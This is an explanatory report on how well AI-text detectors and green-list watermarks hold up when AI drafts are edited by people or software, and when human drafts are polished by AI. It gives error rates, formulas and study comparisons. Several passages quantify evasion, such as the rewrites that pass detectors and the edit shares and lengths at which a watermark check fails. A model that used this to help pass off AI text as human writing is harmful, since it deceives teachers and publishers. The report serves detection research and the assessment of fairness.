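Epoch AI did not test manual editing or paraphrasing tools, and the products it tested have since changed. It tested Pangram 3.3.2, a correction released on 18 May, five days after version 3.3. Pangram (2026) expected the correction to change under 3% of predictions. The company has since released Pangram 4, which it says catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags about one human document in 24,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Pangram planned to withdraw version 3 at the end of September 2026.

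### Text rewritten by software

Automatic rewriting has been tested more often than human editing because software is easier to test than people, but the results conflict. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI texts through a commercial rewriting tool. Pangram still missed at most 5% of them in any genre, while Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21% and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) dealt with the reports that scientists write on one another's papers. Pangram labelled all the fully AI-generated reports as AI before automatic rewriting and 44.6% of them afterwards. Binoculars and two other open detectors labelled every rewritten report as human. Pangram's "Mixed" verdicts made a great difference here. Under a rule that forbids all AI use, where "Mixed" also counts as a breach, it flagged 92.8% of the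 rewritten reports that broke the rule. (The two percentages may not refer to the same reports, since a total ban also covers human reports that AI has polished.)

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which used published abstracts, more than 96% of the AI-labelled rewrites got past Pangram and GPTZero after further automatic rewriting. Pangram, however, says that version 4 catches the AI part of such text 98.83% of the time across 13 common rewriting tools. The texts, rewriting methods and detector versions differ, so neither figure can be applied to other settings, least of all to editing by people.

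### Part-human text

Several studies from 2026 tested texts that mix human and AI writing. None is as clear about the editing as Beemo or Humanize-16K, whose teams described the editors and their instructions.

Turnitin estimates the percentage of a submission that AI wrote. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, tested it on 81 sample essays. Some were written entirely by people, some entirely by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and some were mixtures. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays, but its estimates were often too high for essays with 15–40% AI text and consistently too low for those with 70–100%.

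Part of this pattern probably follows from how the scale works. An essay that is 100% AI can't score too high, so every error there is an underestimate. Turnitin doesn't report scores below 20%, so an essay with 15% AI text gets either no score or one that is too high. Neither effect explains underestimates at 70% or overestimates at 35%.

Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, replied that the scores at least rise with the amount of AI writing, and that a small set of artificially mixed documents may not behave like real submissions. The second point matters more for post-editing. In an essay made of separate human and AI paragraphs, the true percentage of AI writing can be found by counting words. If a student has corrected an AI draft throughout, there is no agreed percentage, since the figure depends on whether one counts words or sentences. Times Higher Education doesn't report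 how Atamhenwan made his mixtures.

Ashley Kulp, at Johnson and Wales University in the United States, designed a study closer to post-editing. Kulp (2026) collected the discussion sections of 200 research articles on Alzheimer's disease and used four versions of each: the human original, an AI version, an AI version altered to seem human, and a hybrid with a 30% rewrite. Five publicly accessible detectors each scored the same 500 of these 800 texts, which were all 400 purely human or purely AI texts and a random sample of 100 from the other two kinds. If that sample was evenly split, each detector's result for hybrids rests on about 50 texts.

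A 30% rewrite falls between light and heavy editing, but the abstract of Kulp's poster contains no scores. It also leaves unclear whether a person or a program did the rewriting, and whether 30% refers to words or sentences. Kulp concludes that detectors need further development.

*Trusting AI to detect AI* (2026) is much larger, covering 13 commercial and open detectors and more than 280,000 samples of student coursework, theses and program code. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on code and short coursework, which fits what Jabarian and Imas found about length. In the worst case, a "hybrid editing strategy" let 88% of AI-generated content pass as human. The abstract does not identify who or what did the editing.

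Newspaper articles are written and edited for actual use, but nobody knows which of them contain AI writing. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. Even with GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, the two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. Epoch AI found much less disagreement on plainly prompted text, where the two differed on at most two of 297 passages. Editing by journalists could explain some of the additional disagreement, as could the older version of Pangram used in the newspaper study or errors by either detector.

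The most direct tests of small changes are a few informal trials with Pangram, which *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) presents as exploratory, not as a benchmark. Three scientific abstracts written by a language model still scored 100% AI after changes to their syntax, punctuation or sentence length. But an English text by a language model fell from 89% to 65% or 79% when its paragraphs were reordered and its sentences left unchanged. An AI-made French translation of an abstract from *Science* fell from 50% to 32% when four subheadings were removed.

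Those results come from single texts, and the scores may differ between Pangram versions. Still, they are consistent with a classifier that scores whole stretches of text rather than individual words. Rewording a sentence may not change the score, while a layout change that leaves the edit share at zero can change it by 18 points.

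## Human drafts polished by AI

In the experiments so far, an AI wrote the first draft and a person or a program changed it. People also write drafts themselves and ask a chatbot to improve them. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the chatbot to work on text the user had supplied.

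The library sentence shows why AI polishing is a problem for detectors. In the earlier example, a chatbot wrote "an important meeting place" and "weekly events", and a person changed them to "a popular meeting place" and "weekly talks". Suppose instead that a student writes the version with "popular" and "talks", and a chatbot changes those words to "important" and "events". The student wrote 17 of the 20 words, but the result is identical to the sentence the chatbot wrote by itself, so any detector that relies only on the wording must give both the same score.

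Long human and AI drafts rarely end up identical after editing, but detectors can still give them similar scores. Tang and colleagues tested this on HART, which includes 2,000 human drafts edited by AI and about 2,000 AI drafts that a model, a tool or a person rewrote to sound human. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than chance, so they tended to score the human drafts as more AI-like. Tang and colleagues' own detector reached 0.77. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 74% of the rewritten AI drafts when the human texts were unedited. When AI had edited the human texts too, it caught only 45% of them, because the threshold had to be higher to keep false positives at 5%.

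### APT-Eval

Saha and Feizi (2025) built the APT-Eval dataset for *Almost AI, Almost Human* from 300 human texts written before chatbots were common, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Each of five AI models, including GPT-4o and the much older and smaller Llama 2 7B, polished every text eleven times. Four of the instructions specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified a percentage of words to change, from 1% to 75%. After removing versions that had drifted too far in meaning, Saha and Feizi ran the remaining texts, about 14,400, through twelve detectors.

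"Extremely minor" polishing was often little more than proofreading. In a sample blog post about a new house, GPT-4o added commas, capitalised "wednesday", corrected "then" to "than" and marked film titles with asterisks. Detectors can still flag a human text after such changes. GLTR, an old detector that looks at how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged 41% of the texts that had received "extremely minor" polishing. When GPT-4o was told to change 1% of the words, GLTR still flagged 27%.

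The table covers GLTR and the three commercial services. The polished texts are those to which Llama 2 made extremely minor changes.

| Detector | Originals flagged, as published | Originals flagged, recalculated | Polished texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 6.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 42.6% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 15.0% | 64.7% |

The recalculated column corrects what appears to be an error in the published rates. GPTZero's 7.5% can't be a share of the 300 human originals, since that would be 22.5 texts. Saha and Feizi set the thresholds on those 300 texts together with 300 AI texts, and the published rates are consistent with dividing the number of false positives by all 600. If so, the actual false positive rates were twice as high, and polishing made GPTZero's flags about four times as common, rather than nearly nine times as the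 published rates imply.

On average, the detectors flagged 45% of Llama 2's extremely minor polishes, compared with 25–32% for the other four models. Llama 2 probably changed the texts more than the instruction asked, because about a third of its extremely minor versions failed the check on meaning, while nearly all of GPT-4o's passed.

The thresholds are another reason for caution. Saha and Feizi chose the one that gave each detector the highest accuracy, 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero on scales from 0 to 1. Flagging only scores above 0.5 would produce fewer flags, though perhaps not many fewer for Pangram, since Thai and colleagues found that it gave nearly every APT-Eval text a score very close to 0 or 1.

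Detectors did not reliably flag texts more often when AI had polished them more heavily. A detector built on the language model RoBERTa flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the polishing model was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was told to change 75%. The models didn't follow these instructions exactly (when told to change 75%, GPT-4o produced versions that differed from the originals by an average of 38%), but the actual amount of change still varied widely. A flag from such a detector is therefore very weak evidence of how much the AI did.

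### What happens as the AI edits more

Tang and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of editing more directly in November 2026. They used 936 human drafts from the GEN collection, which Shan, Lee and Hao built for *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). The collection contains encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, paper abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit. Each draft had three AI-edited versions, one in each band of the table. The edit share is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. In every row, the detectors had to distinguish the human drafts from the same 936 texts written entirely by AI.

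| Edit share of the human drafts | AUROC, Tang and colleagues' detector | AI texts it caught at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.935 | 79% | 0.459 |
| 20–40% | 0.881 | 69% | 0.332 |
| 40–60% | 0.823 | 58% | 0.275 |
| 60–80% | 0.777 | 52% | 0.220 |

The AI texts stay the same throughout, so the whole decline comes from human drafts scoring more like AI text. In the bottom row, Binoculars gives the human draft a higher AI score than the AI text nearly four times out of five.

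A school would normally fix its threshold in advance, so the decline would show up as more false accusations. If scores again follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs imply that a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the untouched drafts would flag about 12% of those in the 20–40% band, 21% in the 40–60% band and 28% in the 60–80% band. The catch rates give lower estimates of 9%, 15% and 19%. Both sets of estimates are rough, but in each the rate at least triples by the time AI has changed most of the draft.

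The lowest band starts at 20%, so the test does not cover drafts in which a chatbot corrected a few words. APT-Eval covers that range, but it uses older detectors and editors.

### Detectors that grade AI involvement

Thai and colleagues, three of whom work for Pangram, argue that a yes-or-no verdict is the wrong output for polished text. Their detector, EditLens, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much AI editing a text contains. To train it, they had AI models edit human texts under a wide range of instructions and measured how far each edited version $y$ had moved from its source $x$:

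$$\Delta(x,y)=1-\cos\big(e(x),e(y)\big)$$

Here $e$ is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. (Another version of EditLens used a count of the phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the source.) Edits with a distance below 0.03, such as an added comma, counted as no AI editing. Three people who read a lot of AI text compared pairs of edits, and their judgments of which was heavier agreed moderately well with the measure.

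EditLens learns to predict this distance from the edited text alone, because the source is unavailable in real use. The best prediction is the average distance over all the drafts that could have led to the text, weighted by how likely each is. For the library sentence, that means averaging the distance if a chatbot changed three words with the distance if it wrote all twenty. A middling score may therefore reflect moderate editing or uncertainty about how the text was produced.

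EditLens correctly sorted 90% of Thai and colleagues' own test texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. AI-edited text was the hardest category, with an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right, and a perfect score is 1. On the edited texts, GPTZero scored 0.51 and Pangram 0.43.

The EditLens scores that separate human, AI-edited and AI-generated text depend on the version of the detector and the texts being scored. Shan and colleagues, testing on GEN, treated scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and anything higher as AI-generated. Thai and colleagues' best version separated human text from text with any AI involvement at 0.04, and fully generated text from the rest at 0.96. A score of 0.10 would count as human under the first thresholds and AI-edited under the second,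 so a school would have to calibrate such a detector before using it.

*MixDetect* produces its estimate word by word. During training, software lines up each human draft with its AI-edited version. A word that the AI kept gets a label of 0, a replacement gets a label between 0 and 1 according to how much the meaning changed, and an inserted word gets 1. From the edited text alone, the detector estimates the probability that AI changed each word and the size of the change if it did. It multiplies the two and averages the products over all the words to get the estimate for the whole text.

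In a 100-word text, if AI changed 20 words by 0.3 each, the overall score should be 0.06. If it inserted six entirely new words and changed nothing else, the overall score should also be 0.06, but the word scores would distinguish the two kinds of editing. Deleted words leave nothing to label, so if a chatbot only shortens a draft, the labels provide no direct evidence of it.

An AI-edited word scored above an untouched one 88.5% of the time, so a teacher couldn't safely treat every highlighted word as the chatbot's. The totals are better at telling AI edits from human ones. In a set of 86 argumentative essays, human revision left the average total at about 0.011, while AI editing of the same drafts raised it to 0.59. Every AI-edited version scored higher than both human versions.

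Both detectors also respond when a person edits an AI draft. On Beemo, expert editing lowered EditLens's score in 89% of cases, by 0.33 on average. One round of AI editing raised the score of human texts by 0.38 on average. A score between the extremes therefore doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft. Li and colleagues built a detector, RACE, that infers who created a text from how its clauses connect, and who edited it from the style of individual clauses. They report that it outperformed 12 other methods at sorting texts into four types by creator and editor.

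#### Accuracy on light edits

The smallest edits change the EditLens and *MixDetect* scores only slightly. Thai and colleagues applied nine of the standard commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant, to about 200 human texts. EditLens gave its lowest scores to the output of "Fix any mistakes" and its highest to texts that Grammarly had summarised or made more detailed. *MixDetect* also found only slight changes after "Fix any mistakes", and its average total on APT-Eval rose from 0.085 for extremely minor polishing to 0.317 for major polishing.

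That pattern is more sensible than the older detectors' flat flag rates, and it suits a school that wants to ignore proofreading. But averages can hide large errors in individual cases. The requested degree of polishing correlated at 0.58 with MixDetect's total and at 0.47 with EditLens's score, so many lightly polished texts must have scored higher than heavily polished ones. Part of the scatter comes from the polishing models, which didn't always edit as much or as little as instructed.

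Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested EditLens on passages that recent AI models had written to fill gaps in mathematical papers. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human passages, the better of the two versions tested caught 34% of the AI-written prose and under 1% of the proofs. These passages were entirely AI-generated, which should make them easier to catch than a polished human draft. The threshold is much stricter than the ones Thai and colleagues used, but closer to what a university would need before accusing anyone.

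#### Do AI editors have a style?

Shan and colleagues raise a more basic objection to treating polished text as a weaker form of AI text. They measured 14 features of style in human texts, in texts generated by eight AI models, and in 273,420 texts that three AI models had edited from human sources. Generated texts consistently had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and higher entropy, which here means more even word use. Editing, however, made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy on average, although GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, unlike the other two editing models.

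Editing had its largest effect on lexical density, the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. Lexical density fell in almost every text. The drop is easy to measure by comparing the two versions, but a detector has only the final one, and human writers differ in how densely they write. That probably explains why a classifier based on the 14 features did worse on the task that matters most here, separating edited from human text (AUROC 0.80), than on separating edited from AI-generated text (0.98).

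By contrast, the stronger version of EditLens in this test separated edited text from human text with an AUROC of 0.97, but from generated text with only 0.85. So AI editing does leave traces, though not in the features Shan and colleagues measured. EditLens may have had some advantage, because the 31 editing instructions for GEN came from Thai and colleagues' list, part of which they had used to train it. Averaging the two methods' scores gave AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.99, which suggests each finds evidence the other misses.

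Tang and colleagues found their decline on drafts from the same collection, where edited human text and AI-generated text were easy to tell apart by style. Their detector and Binoculars confuse the two because of what they calculate from word probabilities, so a different kind of detector might falsely flag fewer of these drafts.

### Human texts need editing too

Polishing a text can raise its score on an AI detector even when no AI is involved. *Style as a Confound* uses 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, each before and after professional editing by native speakers. The editing company's policy allowed AI tools only for catching mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation, and many of the manuscripts date from before ChatGPT.

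On the original versions of those older manuscripts, the 13 detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on word ranks. The same editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. More extensive editing generally shifted a detector's scores further in whichever direction they tended to move.

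An author who pays an editor could therefore become more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector the journal uses. Cleaner prose in general may also explain some of the extra flags in APT-Eval, and only a comparison with human proofreading of the same drafts could separate that effect from the effect of AI polishing.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, apply the same reasoning to tests of altered AI text. Researchers usually alter the AI texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Suppose an alteration would raise the detector's score equally for human and AI texts. If researchers alter only the AI texts, those texts stand out more clearly from the human ones, and the detector appears to have improved. The apparent improvement disappears if they alter the human texts in the same way.

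Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on two collections, making the same changes to the human and AI texts. The usual comparison, which alters only the AI texts, showed a higher AUROC than on unaltered text in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and change. None of these gains remained statistically significant when the human texts were altered too. When each threshold was set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, the detectors flagged every altered human text in the worst cases. Some of the changes were artificial, so ordinary proofreading shouldn't be expected to produce such extreme rates.

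Beemo and Humanize-16K edited only the AI drafts, as is usual, so their results apply to a class where some students disguise AI drafts and the others hand in exactly what they typed. If the honest students also polish their essays with AI, HART's figures are more relevant. In HART, AI editing of the human texts cut the catch rate from 74% to 45%.

### Two readings of a light AI edit

A human draft polished by AI can count as AI text (the strict reading) or as human text with AI assistance (the lenient reading). Researchers haven't settled on either reading. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) observes that the field has no common understanding of which uses are harmful, and that dataset creators set their own criteria, sometimes without stating them. Saha and Feizi count it as a false positive when a detector flags a minimally polished draft. Thai and colleagues calculate accuracy under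 both readings.

The effect on error rates is large. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract and separately wrote a new one from the article. For the 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, which are almost certainly human-written, Pangram flagged none of the originals, 64% of the polished versions and 97% of the newly written ones. GPTZero flagged none, 38% and 84%, respectively. The table uses one text of each kind for each of these 306 articles, 918 in total, and counts the errors both ways.

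| | Strict: polished text is AI text | Lenient: polished text is human text |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 306 (0%) | 197 of 612 (32%) |
| Pangram, AI texts missed | 117 of 612 (19%) | 8 of 306 (3%) |
| GPTZero, human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 306 (0%) | 115 of 612 (19%) |
| GPTZero, AI texts missed | 239 of 612 (39%) | 48 of 306 (16%) |

The detectors' flags are the same in both columns. On the strict reading, Pangram has no false positives but misses a fifth of the AI texts. On the lenient reading, it misses almost nothing, but 40% of its flags are wrong. GPTZero lets more polished text through than Pangram, so it looks worse to a journal that bans AI polishing and safer to one that allows it.

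Gemini was told to improve the prose, make it sound more human, and make at least some changes, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for simple proofreading. They also varied by subject. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 92% of the polished versions in theology and 70% in computer science. It also flagged 15% of the recent originals, but nobody knows how many of their authors had already used AI.

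A school that permits polishing can't rely on a false positive rate measured on untouched writing. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f_0$ of untouched drafts and $f_1$ of polished ones, and students polish a share $a$ of their own drafts, the rate that matters is

$$f=(1-a)\,f_0+a\,f_1$$

Pangram's figures for the older abstracts give $f_0 = 0$ and $f_1 = 0.644$. If one student in ten polishes this heavily, $f$ is 6.4%. For $f$ to stay within a policy cap of 1%, no more than about one draft in 64 could be polished this heavily.

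In the abstracts study, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of recent polished abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%. A graded detector makes it easier for a school to match its threshold to its rule. On Thai and colleagues' test texts, EditLens was 94% accurate at finding any AI involvement and 96% accurate at separating fully generated text from everything else, using the two very different thresholds given above. A school that allows polishing would need the higher threshold, but a student who submitted a chatbot's essay after thorough post-editing could then also score below it.

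## Fourteen people try to rewrite a watermark away

AI detectors judge a text by its wording, but some watermarks can be detected by counting tokens. One is the green-list watermark, which a University of Maryland group published in January 2023. Later that year, the group had 14 people try to remove the watermark by rewriting text that contained it.

### Counting green tokens

In the method of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the marking happens while the model writes. For each new token, the software goes through four steps:

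1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key to produce a seed, the starting number for a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share $\gamma$ of the tokens, for example a quarter.
3. The software adds a bonus $\delta$ to the model's raw score for every green token.
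4. The model draws the next token at random as usual, but the probabilities now favour green tokens.

The same preceding token and key always produce the same split, so anyone with the key can reconstruct it. A word may be green after "weekly" and red after "annual".

The bonus makes each green token $e^{\delta}$ times as likely relative to the red ones, which is about 7.4 times for $\delta = 2$. In the library sentence, the model gave "events" a probability of 0.6 after "weekly", "workshops" 0.3 and "talks" 0.1. If only "talks" is green, a bonus of 2 raises its probability from 10% to 45%, and a bonus of 4 raises it to 86%. The bonus has almost no effect when one word is nearly certain. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% after "Barack", a bonus of 2 lowers it to no lower than 99.3%, even when "Obama" is red and every other token is green. Quotations, stock phrases and computer code therefore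 carry a weak watermark.

Checking a text requires the key but not the model. The checker reconstructs the split at each position and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key picks green tokens only by chance, so about a share $\gamma$ of the tokens in a human text will be green. The z-score measures how far the actual count exceeds that expectation:

$$z=\frac{s-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

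Here $s$ is the number of green tokens among $T$ tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance fluctuations. In one 36-token example with $\gamma = 0.25$, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found 28 green tokens where chance predicts 9, which gives a z-score above 7.

They suggest treating a text as watermarked when $z$ exceeds 4, which should happen by chance in roughly 3 of 100,000 human texts. At that threshold, the check caught 99.4% of about 500 unedited 200-token passages from an early open model and flagged no human text. The passages it missed were mostly highly predictable.

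The figure of 3 in 100,000 holds only if the checker counts each repeated pair of tokens once, because a repeated phrase gets the same colours every time. The text also has to be long enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. On short texts, the group found that keeping false positives to 0.1% required a z-score close to 4, while the formula gives 3.09, so a z-score of 4 on a few dozen tokens is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

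### How much text a check needs

Let $\varepsilon$ be the relative surplus of green tokens, so that the text contains $s=\gamma T(1+\varepsilon)$ of them. If $\varepsilon = 1$, green tokens are twice as common as chance predicts. Putting this into the formula for $z$ gives

$$z=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\gamma T}{1-\gamma}}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}$$

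With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a threshold of $z = 4$, the required length is $T = 48/\varepsilon^2$. If half the tokens of an unedited text are green, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 48 tokens are enough.

Editing reduces $\varepsilon$ because a token's evidence survives only if both that token and the one before it, which supplies the seed, are unchanged. If someone changes 20% of the tokens at scattered places, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of neighbouring pairs survive. The surplus falls to 0.64, and the required length rises to 117 tokens.

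Some watermarks take the seed from several preceding tokens. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the general rule: if a person changes a share $d$ of the tokens at random and the seed depends on $h$ preceding tokens, a share $(1-d)^{h+1}$ of the evidence survives. With four preceding tokens, each position depends on five tokens, so only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the evidence survives the same 20% edit.

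For each case, the third column of the table gives the length at which the average text only just reaches the threshold, so the check would still miss about half of the texts that long. The last column estimates the length at which the check would catch 95% of texts, if each token's colour is independent of the others.

| Text | Surplus $\varepsilon$ | Tokens for the average text to reach $z = 4$ | Tokens to catch 95% of texts |
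|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, half the tokens green | 1 | 48 | about 105 |
| 20% changed, seed from one token | 0.64 | 117 | about 250 |
| 20% changed, seed from four tokens | 0.33 | 447 | about 940 |
| Paraphrase that leaves a quarter of the surplus | 0.25 | 768 | about 1,590 |

The required length grows quickly because the checker can't identify which pairs survived. It has to count every position, and the broken pairs add noise without adding evidence. If it could ignore them, losing 36% of the pairs would raise the required length only from 48 to 75 tokens. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, calculations that counted only the surviving tokens overstated the edit rate a watermark can tolerate by a factor of nearly two.

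The light edit of the library sentence shows the difference between the two kinds of seed. If each word counts as one token, changing three words leaves 15 of the 19 neighbouring pairs intact, but only 9 of the 16 groups of five.

Where the changes fall also matters. If a person rewrites 40 consecutive tokens in a text of 200, only 41 pairs or 44 groups of five break, and in either case a text of fewer than 80 tokens would reach the threshold on average. Forty single-word corrections spread across the text break far more pairs and groups. So an editor who changes individual words throughout a chatbot's draft weakens the watermark more than one who replaces a whole paragraph of the same total length.

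The EU code's minimum length for watermarking is 200 tokens. At that length, a text with half its tokens green would on average stay above the detection threshold until scattered edits had changed about 30% of the tokens. If the seed came from four tokens, changing 13% would be enough to bring the text below the threshold, and light editing can easily change that many. Delbianco and colleagues also conclude from their simulation that texts of about 200 tokens may be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing.

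However, when the seed depends on only one preceding token, an outsider who collects enough output can work out which words the watermark favours. Using several tokens makes this much harder. In the 2023 paper that introduced the method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested two or three tokens as a compromise. One variant in their later experiments takes the seed from only one of the four preceding tokens, whichever gets the lowest number from a secret formula, so changing one of the other three usually leaves the seed the same.

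### The rewriting experiment

The 2023 paper that introduced the method did not test rewriting by people, but it predicted that a few sentences left mostly unchanged in a long essay could be enough to trigger detection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested human rewriting with 14 graduate students from a computer science department, some of them non-native speakers of English. The students received dinner for a single 90-minute session, and the three whose rewrites scored lowest would each win a $100 gift card.

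The organisers told the students that the passages contained invisible patterns. The students had to rewrite each passage in their own words, keep its meaning and length, and change it enough that nobody could detect the watermark. They could use a dictionary, a thesaurus and a spell checker but no AI tools, and the organisers asked them to spend at most ten minutes on each passage.

Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, wrote the passages in answer to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. From 2,758 questions, the team selected 60 whose answers were longer than 200 tokens and had z-scores above 9. It used a watermark bonus of 4 instead of the 2 in its machine tests, because Vicuna's word choices are more predictable and the lower bonus left too weak a watermark.

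The students followed the instructions. Their versions scored well above the level that counts as an expert paraphrase, according to an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They also weakened the watermark more than either AI model the team tried. Even so, their text reached the detection threshold of $z = 4$ after about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 500 to 600 words.

By the length formula, an average z-score of 4 at 800 tokens corresponds to a surplus of about 0.24, meaning about 31% of the tokens were green, compared with 25% by chance. An unedited passage of 300 tokens with a z-score of 9 has a surplus of 0.9, so the students removed roughly three-quarters of the signal. The rest probably survived because people who rewrite a passage keep names, technical terms and short phrases. A long word often consists of several tokens, so keeping one preserves part of the watermark.

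The results varied a lot between writers. The check reliably detected the watermark in two students' text after only about 250 tokens, which corresponds to a surplus of about 0.44, nearly twice the average. Another student paraphrased so thoroughly, and submitted so little text, that the check could not reliably detect the watermark. A fourth finished too few passages for a fair comparison.

### What the 800 tokens mean

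The team calculated each writer's score over all of that person's passages joined together. The 14 people rewrote 60 passages, about four each, so reaching 800 tokens took two or three passages. A single rewritten passage would usually have escaped detection. With a surplus of 0.24, a 300-token passage has an expected z-score of about 2.4, and by a rough calculation that treats every writer as average, fewer than one in ten such passages would exceed 4. A teacher with one short essay has less text to test than the researchers did. An editor who receives a novel, or a teacher with a term's worth of one student's essays, has more than enough, provided the student used the same watermarked model throughout.

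Much of the required length also comes from the strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, which detector companies often quote, the threshold is $z = 2.33$, and the average rewritten text would reach it after about 270 tokens. The detector would then catch about half of the single passages, but it would also wrongly flag one honest writer in a hundred.

The experiment makes the watermark look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because the team preselected passages with a strong watermark and doubled the bonus. A bonus of that size is noticeable in the writing. In a separate comparison, readers preferred the answer without a watermark in 109 of 177 ratings, or 62%, so a company selling a chatbot is unlikely to use such a large bonus. With a smaller one, the passages would have started with a lower surplus, and the same rewriting would have left less of it.

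Other features work in the opposite direction. The students were trying to remove the watermark and had a cash incentive to succeed, whereas ordinary post-editing usually leaves far more of the wording in place. The experiment therefore tests deliberate paraphrase and provides little direct evidence about light editing. The similarity measure also doesn't show how many words the students changed, so nobody can use their results to check the calculation for a 20% edit.

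Fourteen students from one department are also too few to show how much writers in general would vary. Professional editors or journalists might do better or worse at the task.

### Paraphrase by machines

The team also had watermarked news-like text rewritten by two AI models, GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Dipper, which was built for paraphrasing. This time the watermark used the ordinary bonus of 2, and the AUROC before rewriting was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 on passages of about 200 tokens. On passages that started at 600 tokens, it stayed above 0.9, although GPT-3.5 had cut them to about 300 tokens and Dipper to about 500. But by the bell-curve estimate used earlier, a test with an AUROC of 0.9 catches fewer than 2% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the rate for $z = 4$.

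Later experiments that report catch rates are less favourable. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a newer watermark that also uses green lists. After a small open model paraphrased each text once, the check still caught 35% of the texts from one model and 57% of those from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased innocent texts. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), after a machine paraphrase, the check missed every green-list text it had caught before. The two studies used different models, thresholds and watermark settings, so their results don't show that paraphrasing has become more effective since 2023. But they make it hard to rely on a green-list watermark after a program has paraphrased the text.

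### Watermarked passages in human text

Some writers copy a paragraph or two from a chatbot into their own document without changing them. The watermark in the copied passage is intact, but the human text around it lowers the document's score. Suppose a document of 600 tokens contains 150 from a chatbot, half of them green. Those 150 tokens alone have a z-score of about 7. The whole document would be expected to contain 150 green tokens by chance and contains about 188, so its z-score is only 3.5, below the threshold.

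Kirchenbauer and colleagues simulated this by inserting watermarked passages into human text, either as one block or as three. Their paper reports the results inconsistently. The introduction gives an AUROC above 0.95 when 150 watermarked tokens are inserted into a human passage of 600, but the results section gives values below 0.85 at 600 tokens and below 0.7 at 200 for documents that are 25% watermarked. A rough calculation with the formula above, assuming that half the watermarked tokens are green, supports the higher figure, giving about 0.99 for a 600-token document that is 25% watermarked. The lower figures may belong to documents that are only 10% watermarked, which the team also tested and for which the same calculation gives about 0.84 at 600 tokens and 0.72 at 200.

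Either way, a single score for the whole document is a poor way to look for one copied paragraph. The Maryland team also tried a check that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score, and it did much better when only a tenth of a document carried the watermark. Others have since developed tests for altered or mixed text, including Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, and *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025); the next section explains how such tests work. (Log search, which the Maryland team tested on the same material, coped at least as well as the watermark with machine paraphrase but worse with copied passages.)

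### Human rewriting since 2023

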